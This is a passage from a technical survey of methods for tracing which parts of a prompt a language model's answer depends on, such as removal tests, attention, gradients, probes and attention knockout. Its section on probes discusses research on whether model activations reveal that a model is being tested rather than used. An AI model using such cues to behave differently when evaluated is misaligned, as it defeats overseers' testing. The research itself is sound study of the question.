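| Sentences kept | Actual probability | Actual logit | Fitted logit | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch sentence and sign-off | 0.92 | 2.44 | 3.62 | 0.97 |
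| Launch sentence only | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.02 | 0.74 |
| Sign-off only | 0.88 | 1.99 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 | −1.77 | 0.15 |

The predictions are about 1.17 logits too high when both sentences or neither are present, and about 1.17 too low when only one is. The launch sentence adds 5.14 logits without the sign-off and 0.45 with it. A linear formula has to use one number for both cases, and the best fit is the average of the two effects, 2.80.

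This average improves on the leave-one-out effects of 0.04 and 0.02 because it identifies both sentences as important. But it poorly predicts the effect of deleting only one of them. The formula predicts that deleting the launch sentence cuts the probability of "Friday" from 0.97 to 0.69, while the true change is from 0.92 to 0.88.

The linear datamodeling score is a perfect 1 despite the problem, because the fitted values put the four subsets in the right order. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that linearity fails when many sources contain the same information, and they advise users to hold out a few removals and calculate the score on those. Judging by the launch example, it is also worth comparing the sizes of the predicted and actual changes. It also makes sense to actually delete the top-scoring sources, first singly and then together, which takes only a few extra runs.

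The problem gets worse with more copies. If m sentences each suffice for the answer, a random subset lacks all of them with probability 1/2ᵐ. That happens about once in 32 runs with five copies and once in 1,024 runs with ten. With ten copies, a typical set of 32 runs therefore includes none in which the answer becomes unlikely, and every copy gets a weight near zero.

Scores are also near zero when the model already knows the answer. In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' randomly chosen examples, Llama-3-8B names the party of the Australian politician Robert Askin, and the highest score in the article is 0.04. The model may have known the answer, or the article may mention the party many times, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. On the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, ContextCite did no better than chance at identifying whether an answer came from memory or from the passages.

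Test sets may understate how often repeated facts cause problems. Yuan and colleagues examined a procedure that masks one page element at a time and discards ambiguous questions. It kept 68% of the questions whose fact appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose fact appeared more than once.

One remedy is to add terms for combinations of sources. In the launch example, a term of −4.69 that applies only when both sentences are present makes the fit exact. *SPEX* (2025) searches for such terms in long inputs without trying every combination. In a 128-sentence document, its strongest three-way term consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reproduced model outputs 20% more faithfully than methods with one score per source. It reports that SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs, and its own method needs about a tenth as many. That is still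 thousands of runs, compared with 99 for exact leave-one-out on 98 sentences.

### Making each run cheaper

AttriBoT, the system that Liu and colleagues built, aims at the leave-one-out effects themselves and reduces the work in three ways.

The first method is to reuse earlier calculations. The keys and values at each position depend only on that position and earlier ones, so deleting the sixtieth sentence leaves those of the first 59 unchanged. The software can store them from the original run and recompute only what comes later. This halves the work on average. In practice, the speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the results were the same apart from small rounding errors.

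The second method is to search in two stages. The software first deletes whole paragraphs one at a time and keeps the few whose removal mattered most. It then deletes single sentences from a context that contains only those paragraphs. For a context of 100 sentences in ten equal paragraphs, exact testing deletes each sentence in turn, so the model reads 100 × 99 = 9,900 sentences. Testing the ten paragraphs and then the 20 sentences in the best two takes 10 × 90 + 20 × 19 = 1,280, about an eighth as many.

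This works if the effect of deleting a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97. The launch notes are an exception, because the effects of deleting the two sentences separately add up to 0.07, while deleting both has an effect of 2.91. If both sentences are in one paragraph, the first stage finds a large effect but the second can't trace it to either sentence. If they are in different paragraphs and the search drops the one with the sign-off, deleting the launch sentence has an effect of 2.89 in the shortened context, compared with 0.04 in the original. Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates before any leave-one-out analysis. This would help with repeated passages from a search engine, but a filter probably wouldn't match the sign-off with the launch sentence.

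The third method is to use a smaller model in place of the large one. The large model writes the response, and the small one scores it with and without each source. Across sentences from HotpotQA, the effects measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70-billion-parameter model, and a 1-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.88. Small models from a different family did somewhat worse. A more careful variant uses the small model only to discard unpromising sources and tests the rest with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten sources included 85% of the sources that stood out for the large model.

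High correlations across many sentences don't guarantee the right result for each one. The small model probably stores fewer facts, so it may need a passage that the large model doesn't. The effect measured on the small model for that prompt wouldn't apply to the large model, which wrote the response.

Liu and colleagues tested combinations of these techniques on about 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. The fastest combinations were more than 300 times as fast as exact leave-one-out and took about a thirtieth of the time the large model needed to generate the response.

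The reported loss of accuracy is a drop of only 10% in mean average precision at a 300-fold speed-up. Mean average precision is higher when a method ranks the right sources near the top. Here, the right sources were sentences that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer, so the figure measures agreement with people about support, which is corroborative attribution. The fast methods were less faithful when measured against the sources that stood out in the large model's exact effects, and their faithfulness declined as the stand-in got smaller.

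In the same experiments, ContextCite needed orders of magnitude more compute to recover those sources equally well. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ContextCite because it treats any difference from the leave-one-out effects as error. In the launch example, ContextCite's weights of 2.80 and 2.59 are far from those effects, but they contain information about redundancy that leave-one-out misses. AttriBoT's techniques suit someone who wants leave-one-out effects quickly, but random removals are the better choice when sources may overlap.

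The number of runs matters most when a tester has to repeat the whole procedure. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's output back through earlier turns of a conversation, and one of its versions uses ContextCite to score the links. Each use of ContextCite takes 64 runs over the conversation, compared with one for the versions based on attention. But for every model tested, tracing step by step gave better results than applying ContextCite once. This is probably because a model's statements can depend on its earlier ones, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence follows from the first, so removing the source of the birth year may barely affect it. A tester who traces the age to the first sentence, and that sentence to the document, finds the source.

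### Choosing the next removal from the results so far

ContextCite draws all of its subsets before any results are available. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each subset based on the results from earlier ones. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the ones that have paid well. Here each source is a machine, and the payout is the average log-probability per token of the saved response.

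Their method, CAMAB, uses a linear formula like ContextCite's but keeps a probability distribution over the weights:

1. Start with a normal distribution centred on zero for every weight.
2. Draw one random set of weights from the current distribution.
3. Build a context from the sources whose drawn weights are positive, and run the model on it.
4. Update the distribution with the result, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

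In the first round, each source has an even chance of inclusion, as in ContextCite. In later rounds, sources that seem to help are more likely to be included, while sources with uncertain weights are still sometimes included and sometimes left out. Each source's score is its mean weight after the last round.

The main rival in the tests was Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of subsets. For Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, the top-k drops per response token were:

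| Runs | CAMAB, k = 1 | SHAP, k = 1 | CAMAB, k = 5 | SHAP, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

CAMAB is clearly better with 20 runs. With 40, it often does as well as SHAP with 60, which is in line with the paper's claim of up to 30% fewer queries. On news summaries, the two are almost level at 40 runs. By 100 runs, SHAP is ahead for both k = 3 and k = 5, probably because CAMAB keeps a source with a clearly positive weight in almost every later subset, so further runs reveal little about the effect of removing it. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution and that methods with broader sampling may do better when the budget is large.

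ContextCite came third at 40 runs on HotpotQA, scoring 0.429 for k = 1 and 0.632 for k = 5. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, its fitting procedure had beaten Kernel SHAP. Pan and colleagues ran ContextCite on their own server and the other methods through commercial services. ContextCite also fitted logits, while the others used average log-probabilities. These differences make the two results hard to reconcile, because the methods' scores may differ partly for reasons other than how they choose subsets.

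CAMAB doesn't need access to the model's internals, but it needs the probability of each token in a saved response. Pan and colleagues say many commercial services supply these probabilities, but Sengupta and colleagues say GPT-type services typically don't offer what is needed to score a fixed response. None of the methods in this section works as published with a service that returns only text.

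### Estimating every effect from derivatives

Unlike the methods described so far, the one in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) comes with a proof that its estimates are close to the exact effects. The proof relies on an assumption about how smoothly the model responds to removal.

They begin by making removal gradual. Each source i gets a setting wᵢ between 0 (fully present) and 1 (deleted). In every attention head, the software multiplies the source's share of the attention by 1 − wᵢ and rescales the weights to add up to one. At wᵢ = 1, no other position can draw on the source, which is equivalent to deleting it while leaving the rest of the text in its original position. The log-probability of the saved response is then a smooth function φ of all the settings, and its Taylor series around the full prompt begins

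φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢwᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ + …

Deleting only source i corresponds to setting wᵢ to 1 and the rest to 0, so the second-order estimate of the change is aᵢ + Tᵢᵢ. The other second-order terms describe how pairs of sources combine and do not contribute to a leave-one-out effect.

One run with backpropagation, the standard procedure for calculating gradients, gives every aᵢ. To find the Tᵢᵢ without calculating the whole table of pairs, the algorithm assigns each source i a random complex number zᵢ and measures how the gradient changes in the direction these numbers define. After rescaling, this gives the sum Σⱼ Tᵢⱼzⱼ for source i. Multiplying that sum by the complex conjugate of zᵢ gives Tᵢᵢ on average, because the products of numbers belonging to different sources average to zero. A single random direction, called a sketch, gives a noisy estimate for every source at once, and the same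 idea extends to higher orders. The algorithm repeats this with new random numbers, drops the most extreme values and averages the rest. It then actually deletes the sources with the noisiest estimates to measure their effects directly.

The assumption, called stability, comes from *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026), which concerns the removal of training data. Let ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ be the overall size of the order-r coefficients, that is, the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if

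‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every B > 0 and every order r ≥ 1

where α(B) is a limit that doesn't depend on r. In plain terms, the higher-order terms must shrink so fast that a few orders describe the function well. The proof uses B = 4, so each order's limit is a quarter of the one before.

If α also stays fixed as the context grows, then with 99% probability the algorithm estimates all leave-one-out effects to within a constant multiple of ε, using on the order of

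√(log(1/ε)) / ε

evaluations. The number of sources doesn't appear in this expression. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the work, but doubling the number of sources doesn't increase the number of evaluations, although each one has more text to process. Adapting Gunn's original method directly would take about log(n)/ε² evaluations.

Liaw and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. It applies to methods that learn about φ only by computing its value, its gradient and the gradient's derivatives in chosen directions. Such a method needs at least as many evaluations, up to a constant factor, to achieve the same accuracy for every stable function. The proof uses functions with only second-order terms, for which the task amounts to estimating the diagonal of a hidden matrix. The bound doesn't cover methods that exploit the network's structure, such as AttriBoT, which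 reuses stored keys and values.

Each evaluation also takes more compute than an ordinary run, because it carries derivatives of several orders through the network and back. For ε = 1/16 and a 1% chance of failure, the constants in the proof require more than 13,000 evaluations, and the algorithm tests every source when there are fewer sources than that. Constants in such proofs are often loose, so the method may need far fewer evaluations in practice, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that it needs fewer than testing every source in a document of ordinary length.

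In a small experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve invented news items and asked what colour a certain institute's heat-sensitive coating turns. Only the seventh item contains the answer, blue. They first ranked the items by gradient, which put the seventh first, and measured its effect with an exact deletion. As expected, removing it lowered the log-probability of the response the most. They then kept that item in place and sketched the other eleven, in 128 trials with eight sketches each. The new sketches varied less from trial to trial than the same number of Gunn's, and the estimated size of the coefficients fell over the first four orders.

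So the gradient and one ordinary deletion identified the item that mattered, while the sketches estimated the effects of items that hardly mattered. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment extremely minimal and note that testing all twelve items exactly may well be faster.

The falling coefficients are consistent with stability but can't establish it. The condition must hold for every order, and the useful form of the guarantee also requires α to stay fixed as the context gets longer. Four orders on one prompt, with the most important item held in place, are weak evidence for either. Stability also depends on how the software makes removal gradual, and Liaw and colleagues point out that some methods won't satisfy the condition.

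If the condition does hold, the theorem guarantees accurate leave-one-out effects, along with their blindness to repetition.

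## Reading attention, gradients and activations without intervening

The methods described so far rerun the model with part of the prompt removed or changed. An ordinary run already produces attention weights and activations, and one backward pass adds gradients. Reading these signals takes little compute and leaves the prompt unchanged. But none of them measures what the model would have done without a given sentence, so researchers have to check them against the results of actually removing sentences.

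### Attention weights

Testers usually compute a source's attention score by taking the attention weight each of its tokens receives while the model writes the response, averaging that weight over all heads in all layers, and summing the averages across the source's tokens. Longer sources tend to score higher because they have more tokens to sum.

The largest attention weights often go to a token that contributes almost nothing. A head's weights must add up to one, so even a head with nothing to contribute must give weight to some token. Many heads give it to the first token of the prompt, and a token used this way is called an attention sink. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) cites Cancedda's finding that the first token's vector lies almost entirely in directions that barely affect the scores of possible next tokens. Suppose a head gives the first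 token a weight of 0.80 and "Friday" a weight of only 0.15, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 4. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.08, while "Friday" adds one of length 0.60. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, mentions a correction by Kobayashi and colleagues that accounts for the size of the weighted vectors.

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention explains predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights correlated poorly with gradients and leave-one-out effects, although those two measures agreed well with each other. They could also shuffle a trained model's attention weights, or search for very different ones, and get nearly the same prediction. They concluded that the original attention weights can't be a faithful explanation.

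Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlation convincing but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternatives separately for each input, and no trained model had produced them. A classifier that reduces a 179-token film review to a single number can also reach that number with many different sets of attention weights, which doesn't show that the model's own weights are uninformative. Wiegreffe and Pinter then forced some models to spread their attention evenly. On classifying news topics, this hardly changed the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1 (0.960, compared with 0.964), so such datasets couldn't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions. On diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

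They also gave the learned weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. It scored 0.753 on the diabetes task with those weights and 0.404 with uniform weights, so the learned weights contained information about which words matter. But the firm conclusions on both sides concern small recurrent networks with a single attention layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and the practical problem is choosing which of them to read.

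### Learning how much each head should count

Averaged attention did poorly on Phi-3-mini when Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with ContextCite. It counts every head equally, although some heads copy words from the context and others do unrelated work. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which Phi-3.5-mini reads a report of an American football game and lists a kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 puts high weights on those three numbers in the report, while two other heads put theirs on seemingly unrelated text. Averaged attention gives its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

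Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient:

score of source s = Σ over heads h of θ_h × A_h(s)

Here A_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to the tokens of s, averaged over the tokens of the response. To learn the coefficients θ_h for a given model, the researchers:

1. Collected 2,000 prompts with the model's responses.
2. For each response, drew 32 random subsets of the context's tokens, blocked attention to all the others, and recorded the probability of the response.
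3. Chose the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the logits of those probabilities.

The coefficients then stay fixed, so scoring a new response requires only its attention weights, which the software can recompute from the activations in less than half the time of an ordinary run.

The researchers tested AT2 with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on four datasets of questions and news summaries. AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradient sizes on both the top-5 log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score. It did about as well as a ContextCite-style formula fitted to many removals for each response, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself. AT2 also traced a small reasoning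 model's final answers to sentences in its intermediate reasoning.

Learning AT2's coefficients takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 responses at 32 runs each. AT2 therefore makes sense for testing thousands of responses from one model, but is a poor choice for testing a single response.

Step 3 also limits what AT2's scores mean. A correlation stays the same if all the scores double, so training doesn't make them reflect the size of a source's effect. If a model already knows the answer and no source matters, one source will still get the highest score, whereas ContextCite's weights would all be close to zero. To find the size of the effect with AT2, the tester has to delete the top source and measure the change.

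### Gradients

Let f be the log-probability of the response and xₜ the vector that represents token t at the start of the network. The gradient ∂f/∂xₜ gives the rate at which f changes as each number in xₜ changes. Testers commonly turn it into a single score in one of two ways:

gradient size = ‖∂f/∂xₜ‖

input × gradient = xₜ · ∂f/∂xₜ

The gradient size measures how sensitive the response is to a small change in the token's vector, xₜ. It is never negative, so an old note giving Thursday as the launch day could score as high as the sentence giving Friday. Input × gradient can be positive or negative, and is a straight-line estimate of how far f would fall if xₜ shrank to zero.

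A straight-line estimate fails when an effect levels off, as it does with repeated facts. Let a and b be the amounts of the launch sentence and of the sign-off "See you all on Friday" that are present, each between 0 and 1, and suppose that

f = a + b − ab

This equals 1 if either sentence is fully present and 0 if both are absent. The rate of change with respect to a is 1 − b, which is zero when the sign-off is present. The same holds for b with the roles swapped, so when both sentences are present, both get a gradient of zero even though the answer depends entirely on them.

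Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), avoids this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, an input with the information taken out, to the real input x. The score of the i-th input number is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

In the example, a and b rise together from 0 to 1, so the rate 1 − b falls from 1 to 0 and averages 1/2. Each sentence therefore gets a score of 1/2. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) if f is differentiable everywhere. In practice, the software averages the gradient at a number of points on the path. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to get within 5% of the exact integral.

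However, the scores don't show how the sentences combine. If each sentence independently added half of the effect, so that f = (a + b)/2, each would still score 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

The choice of baseline is also an open question. A black image is a common baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent. With any baseline, most points on the path are blended vectors that match no real words, so the objection to unnatural inputs also applies here, even though nobody has edited the prompt.

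### Gradient scores compared with real removals

*Jacobian Scopes* extends the gradient size to properties of the output other than the probability of one token. Let y be the vector from which the model calculates the probabilities of the next token. The score of token t is

influence = ‖vᵀ ∂y/∂xₜ‖

where v is a direction chosen to suit the question. In Semantic Scope, v is the direction that raises the score of one chosen word. In Fisher Scope, it is the direction in which a small change to y most alters the whole set of probabilities. In Temperature Scope, v points along y itself, and the score measures influence on the model's confidence. In one example, Semantic Scope traced a small Llama model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

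The researchers tested six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on German-to-English translation and on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word depends on earlier clues. They zeroed the vectors of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. The table gives the average fall across those three percentages for three of the twelve combinations of model and task. Higher numbers are better.

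| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| Input × gradient | 1.12 | 1.39 | 1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | 1.16 | 1.34 | 1.06 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.20 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.17 | 1.55 | 0.99 |

The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations, though often by a small margin. Integrated gradients won on Gemma-3 4B translation, and one comparison was inconclusive. All the gradient methods did far better than random choice. A Scope needs only one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward run.

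Integrated gradients needs many passes and still came last among the gradient methods on Llama-3.2 3B, so its better theoretical properties don't guarantee better results. Because the test removes many tokens at once, it shows that the top-scoring tokens matter as a group, but not that a particular sentence matters.

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared integrated gradients with the effects of removing individual adjustments to a model's activations, rather than pieces of text. They gave two models people's accounts of moral disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts also contained the remark "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." For a fixed response, they trained a small network to adjust the activations in a middle layer so that the output probabilities moved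 towards those the model would give with the remark added or taken away. They used integrated gradients to score the adjustment at each position, then checked the scores by cancelling single adjustments and measuring the change in the output.

For each response, they checked the five adjustments with the largest scores and five random ones. The median rank correlation between score and measured effect was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The size of the adjustment alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53, so the gradients added some information.

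When Im and colleagues included every token, for ten responses from each model, the correlation was lower. They suspect that noise matters more there because most tokens have scores close to zero. Selecting the tokens probably also raised the first correlation, since a mixture of top scorers and random picks covers a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. Integrated gradients therefore looks useful for shortlisting tokens but less reliable for ranking the rest. This is only indirect evidence that the method would work for testing a sentence in a prompt, because the scores are for adjustments made by a trained network, not for the words of the sentence.

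Many of the highest scores were at spaces, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5% of the four-space indents scored in the top 5% of positions. By the middle layers, the vector at a space or line break can evidently contain information from elsewhere in the text, so an activation isn't necessarily about the word at its position.

### Probes for context and memory

An activation probe can test whether the answer came from the context at all, which is a broader question than attention or gradients usually address. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained such probes for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Examples in which the true source is known are hard to get. To create them, the researchers took names from Wikipedia passages and asked each model for those names in three ways without giving the answer. If the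 model produced the name in any of these tests, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence from memory. If the model failed all three, they left the name in, so the model had to read it from the passage.

The probe was a logistic regression on a weighted combination of activations from all layers. It scored an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 on activations from the first token of the answer. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording helps predict the label but falls far short of determining it.

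However, the training examples also differ in a simpler way. The answer appears in the prompt in every context example and in none of the memory examples. A probe could do well by detecting whether the model has just written a word that it has already seen, and three further tests on questions from SQuAD bear on this:

| What the model had | Result |
|---|---|
| A fact it knew and an irrelevant paragraph | The probe labelled 92% of answers as memory |
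| A fact it knew and a paragraph that also gave the answer | The probe labelled 87.1% as context |
| A fact it knew and an unrelated paragraph containing the answer's exact words | Accuracy was 72.4%, and 54.1% for a more complex probe |

The 92% shows that the probe doesn't simply detect that a paragraph is present. Brink and colleagues take the 87.1% as evidence that the probe isn't merely detecting whether the model has learned the fact, which is sound. They also take it as a sign that models tend to use the context when either source would be enough, but this doesn't follow, because a probe that detects repeated words would also label these answers as context. In the third test, accuracy fell well below the 92% or more that the probe reached on ordinary questions, which suggests that repetition does affect it. This is uncertain, though, because the researchers didn't check that the paragraphs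 were unrelated, and a model may copy a word even from an unrelated paragraph.

A better check uses prompts in which the context contradicts what the model learned in training, as in Abbas and colleagues' replacement test. The probe's F1 on these prompts was 0.77 to 0.81, which was clearly lower than on the original data but higher than the 0.64 to 0.76 of an earlier probe trained on such conflicts.

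Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, study cases in which the context and the model's memory may agree, by running the model with and without a passage. At each layer they calculate

shift = (h with passage − h without passage) · v

where h is the activation at the last token and v is the main direction in which activations move when a passage is added. A classifier then uses the shifts from several layers to predict whether the passage was in the model's training data. Across nine models it achieved an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the probability of the text got no higher than 0.60.

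The model might be able to recite a passage from its training data, but that doesn't mean it did. Yu and colleagues say their method can't certify the source of an individual response. The two sets of passages also differ in age, with the training passages dating from before March 2017 and the others from after January 2018. Matching them by topic changed the AUROC by at most 0.06, but the signal collapsed on another set of Wikipedia texts. The classifier may therefore be detecting something specific to the first dataset as well as whether the model saw a passage in training.

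Kuleshova and colleagues use a measure that needs neither a second run nor a trained probe. They look at what they call the dark space, the directions in which a change to an activation has the least effect on the scores of possible next tokens. With P as the projection onto those directions, their measure of reliance on context is

dark matter ratio = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖

To investigate why this might work, they shuffled the dark components among the positions of a prompt in four layers of Qwen3-8B. The passages contained an altered fact. The model preferred the passage's answer to the real one in 88% of cases before the shuffle and 22% after. Shuffling other directions, chosen to do equal damage to ordinary text prediction, left the figure at 81%. Answers to questions without a passage hardly changed. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the figure fell from 83% to 65%.

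So the dark space plays a part in using the context, at least in Qwen3-8B, but this doesn't show that the ratio measures how much one answer relied on the context. Kuleshova and colleagues tested the ratio mainly as part of DarkLens, a detector for finding responses with claims the source text doesn't support. DarkLens had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.77, often the best of the methods compared. Its best result was on Mistral-7B, where a simple score based on the model's token probabilities reached 0.75. The test labels record whether the source text supports the response, so they can't be used to tell whether the context caused it. A ratio for the whole context also can't identify the sentence that mattered.

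### What a probe may be detecting

Research on a different property shows how easily a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. Several researchers have reported that activations reveal whether a model is being tested or used by an ordinary person. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, points out that test questions usually have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, while users' messages don't. Devbunova trained a standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages of similar length, then had another model rewrite users' messages as benchmark-style questions. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four types of prompt in the table, so that format no longer revealed the label.

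| Prompts | Standard probe: labelled as tests | Second probe: labelled as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe was nearly perfect on the kinds of prompt it was trained on, but it had learned to detect the format. Rewriting messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect.

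The second probe may have learned to recognise the sources of its prompts, since all of its casual test prompts came from one dialogue dataset and all of its rewritten messages from one model. Devbunova concludes that it learned the underlying idea of a test, but both probes labelled every prompt from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests used to test models, as ordinary use. The study covers only one model and only linear probes, and Devbunova doesn't claim that models can't recognise tests.

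Probes for context and memory could fail in the same way, with repeated words in place of lettered options. But even a probe that detects the right property may be reading part of the activation that doesn't affect the answer. A linear probe calculates w · h + b, where h is the activation and training sets w and b to match the researcher's labels. Later layers process h with their own weights, which aren't used to train the probe. If those layers don't use the direction w, changing h along it would reverse the probe's label without changing the answer. Karim and colleagues' probes, for example, often recovered the correct value when the model had named the wrong one.

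Evidence that a probe uses a signal can be mistaken for evidence that the model uses it. Yu and colleagues added noise to blocks of layers and found that their classifier performed worse, which they describe as causal evidence. This result shows that those layers help preserve the information the classifier uses. To show that the model also uses that information, they would have had to measure how the noise affected the model's answers.

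## Blocking and replacing signals inside the network

A tester can check whether a model uses a signal inside the network by blocking or replacing that signal during a run and seeing whether the answer changes. The prompt stays the same, and the tester can alter as little as one connection between two words in one layer. These tests need full access to the network, so outside researchers can run them only on models with downloadable weights.

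### Blocking attention to the fact

Information moves between positions only through attention, so blocking attention to a fact keeps later positions from reading it. Attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), does this by changing the scores that a head converts into attention weights. For each chosen pair of positions, the software sets

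score(t, t′) = −∞

in every head of the chosen layers, where t is the position that reads and t′ is a position in the fact. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to the power of minus infinity is zero, so t takes nothing from t′ in those layers.

Suppose a head at the last position gives a weight of 0.60 to "Friday", 0.30 to the first token and 0.10 to everything else. Blocking "Friday" before the softmax changes these weights to 0, 0.75 and 0.25, because the softmax makes them add up to one. The head now takes more from the other tokens, which could itself affect the answer. To avoid this, He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, set the weight to zero after the softmax. The other weights stay at 0.30 and 0.10, but they add up to only 0.40, which never happens in a normal run.

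Blocking attention to a fact from every later position in every layer amounts to deleting the fact, but a narrower block can show where the fact enters the computation. Geva and colleagues used sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models correctly completed with "Apple". In GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), they stopped the last position from attending to the subject, "Beats Music", in windows of nine and five neighbouring layers respectively. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the sentence cut it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before information about the subject. The answer came from the models' parameters, so the experiment shows how the models process the question, not how they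 copy an answer from the prompt.

The result depends on which layers are blocked. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to Mamba, a family of models that use a different mechanism in place of standard attention. Blocking the subject in the later middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in these models too. The drop was largest in the smallest models, perhaps because a nine-layer window covered 37.5% of their layers. In Mamba-1, stopping the last position from drawing on itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1. Endy and colleagues don't explain this increase. A large change after a block therefore doesn't always mean that the model lost information it needed.

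### Information that has already moved

Blocking attention to a fact can fail if the fact has already reached another position. In the launch notes, the vector at the full stop after "Friday" may contain the day by layer 5. If the tester blocks the last position's attention to "Friday" in layers 15 to 20, the last position can still get the day from the full stop. Geva and colleagues call this information leakage and block several layers at once to reduce it. If a block has no effect, the model may not have used the fact, or it may have used a copy.

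Other positions in the prompt can also matter without holding a copy of the information. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B short texts such as "einstein is my friend", followed by a question asking for the friend's name, using 100 names in five templates. They then blocked the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the position that produces the answer still attend to it. Almost half the time, the model referred to the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the templates, it often gave a wrong name or no name at all.

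In those two templates, the answering position paid much less attention than normal to the name in the late layers. When the researchers restored its normal attention weights, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. The other words had evidently been helping the answering position find the name. It could copy the name from those words only in special cases, such as when the text also called Einstein "a physicist". So blocking a connection can hurt the answer by redirecting attention in later layers, even if that connection wasn't carrying the fact to the answer.

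### Controls for a block

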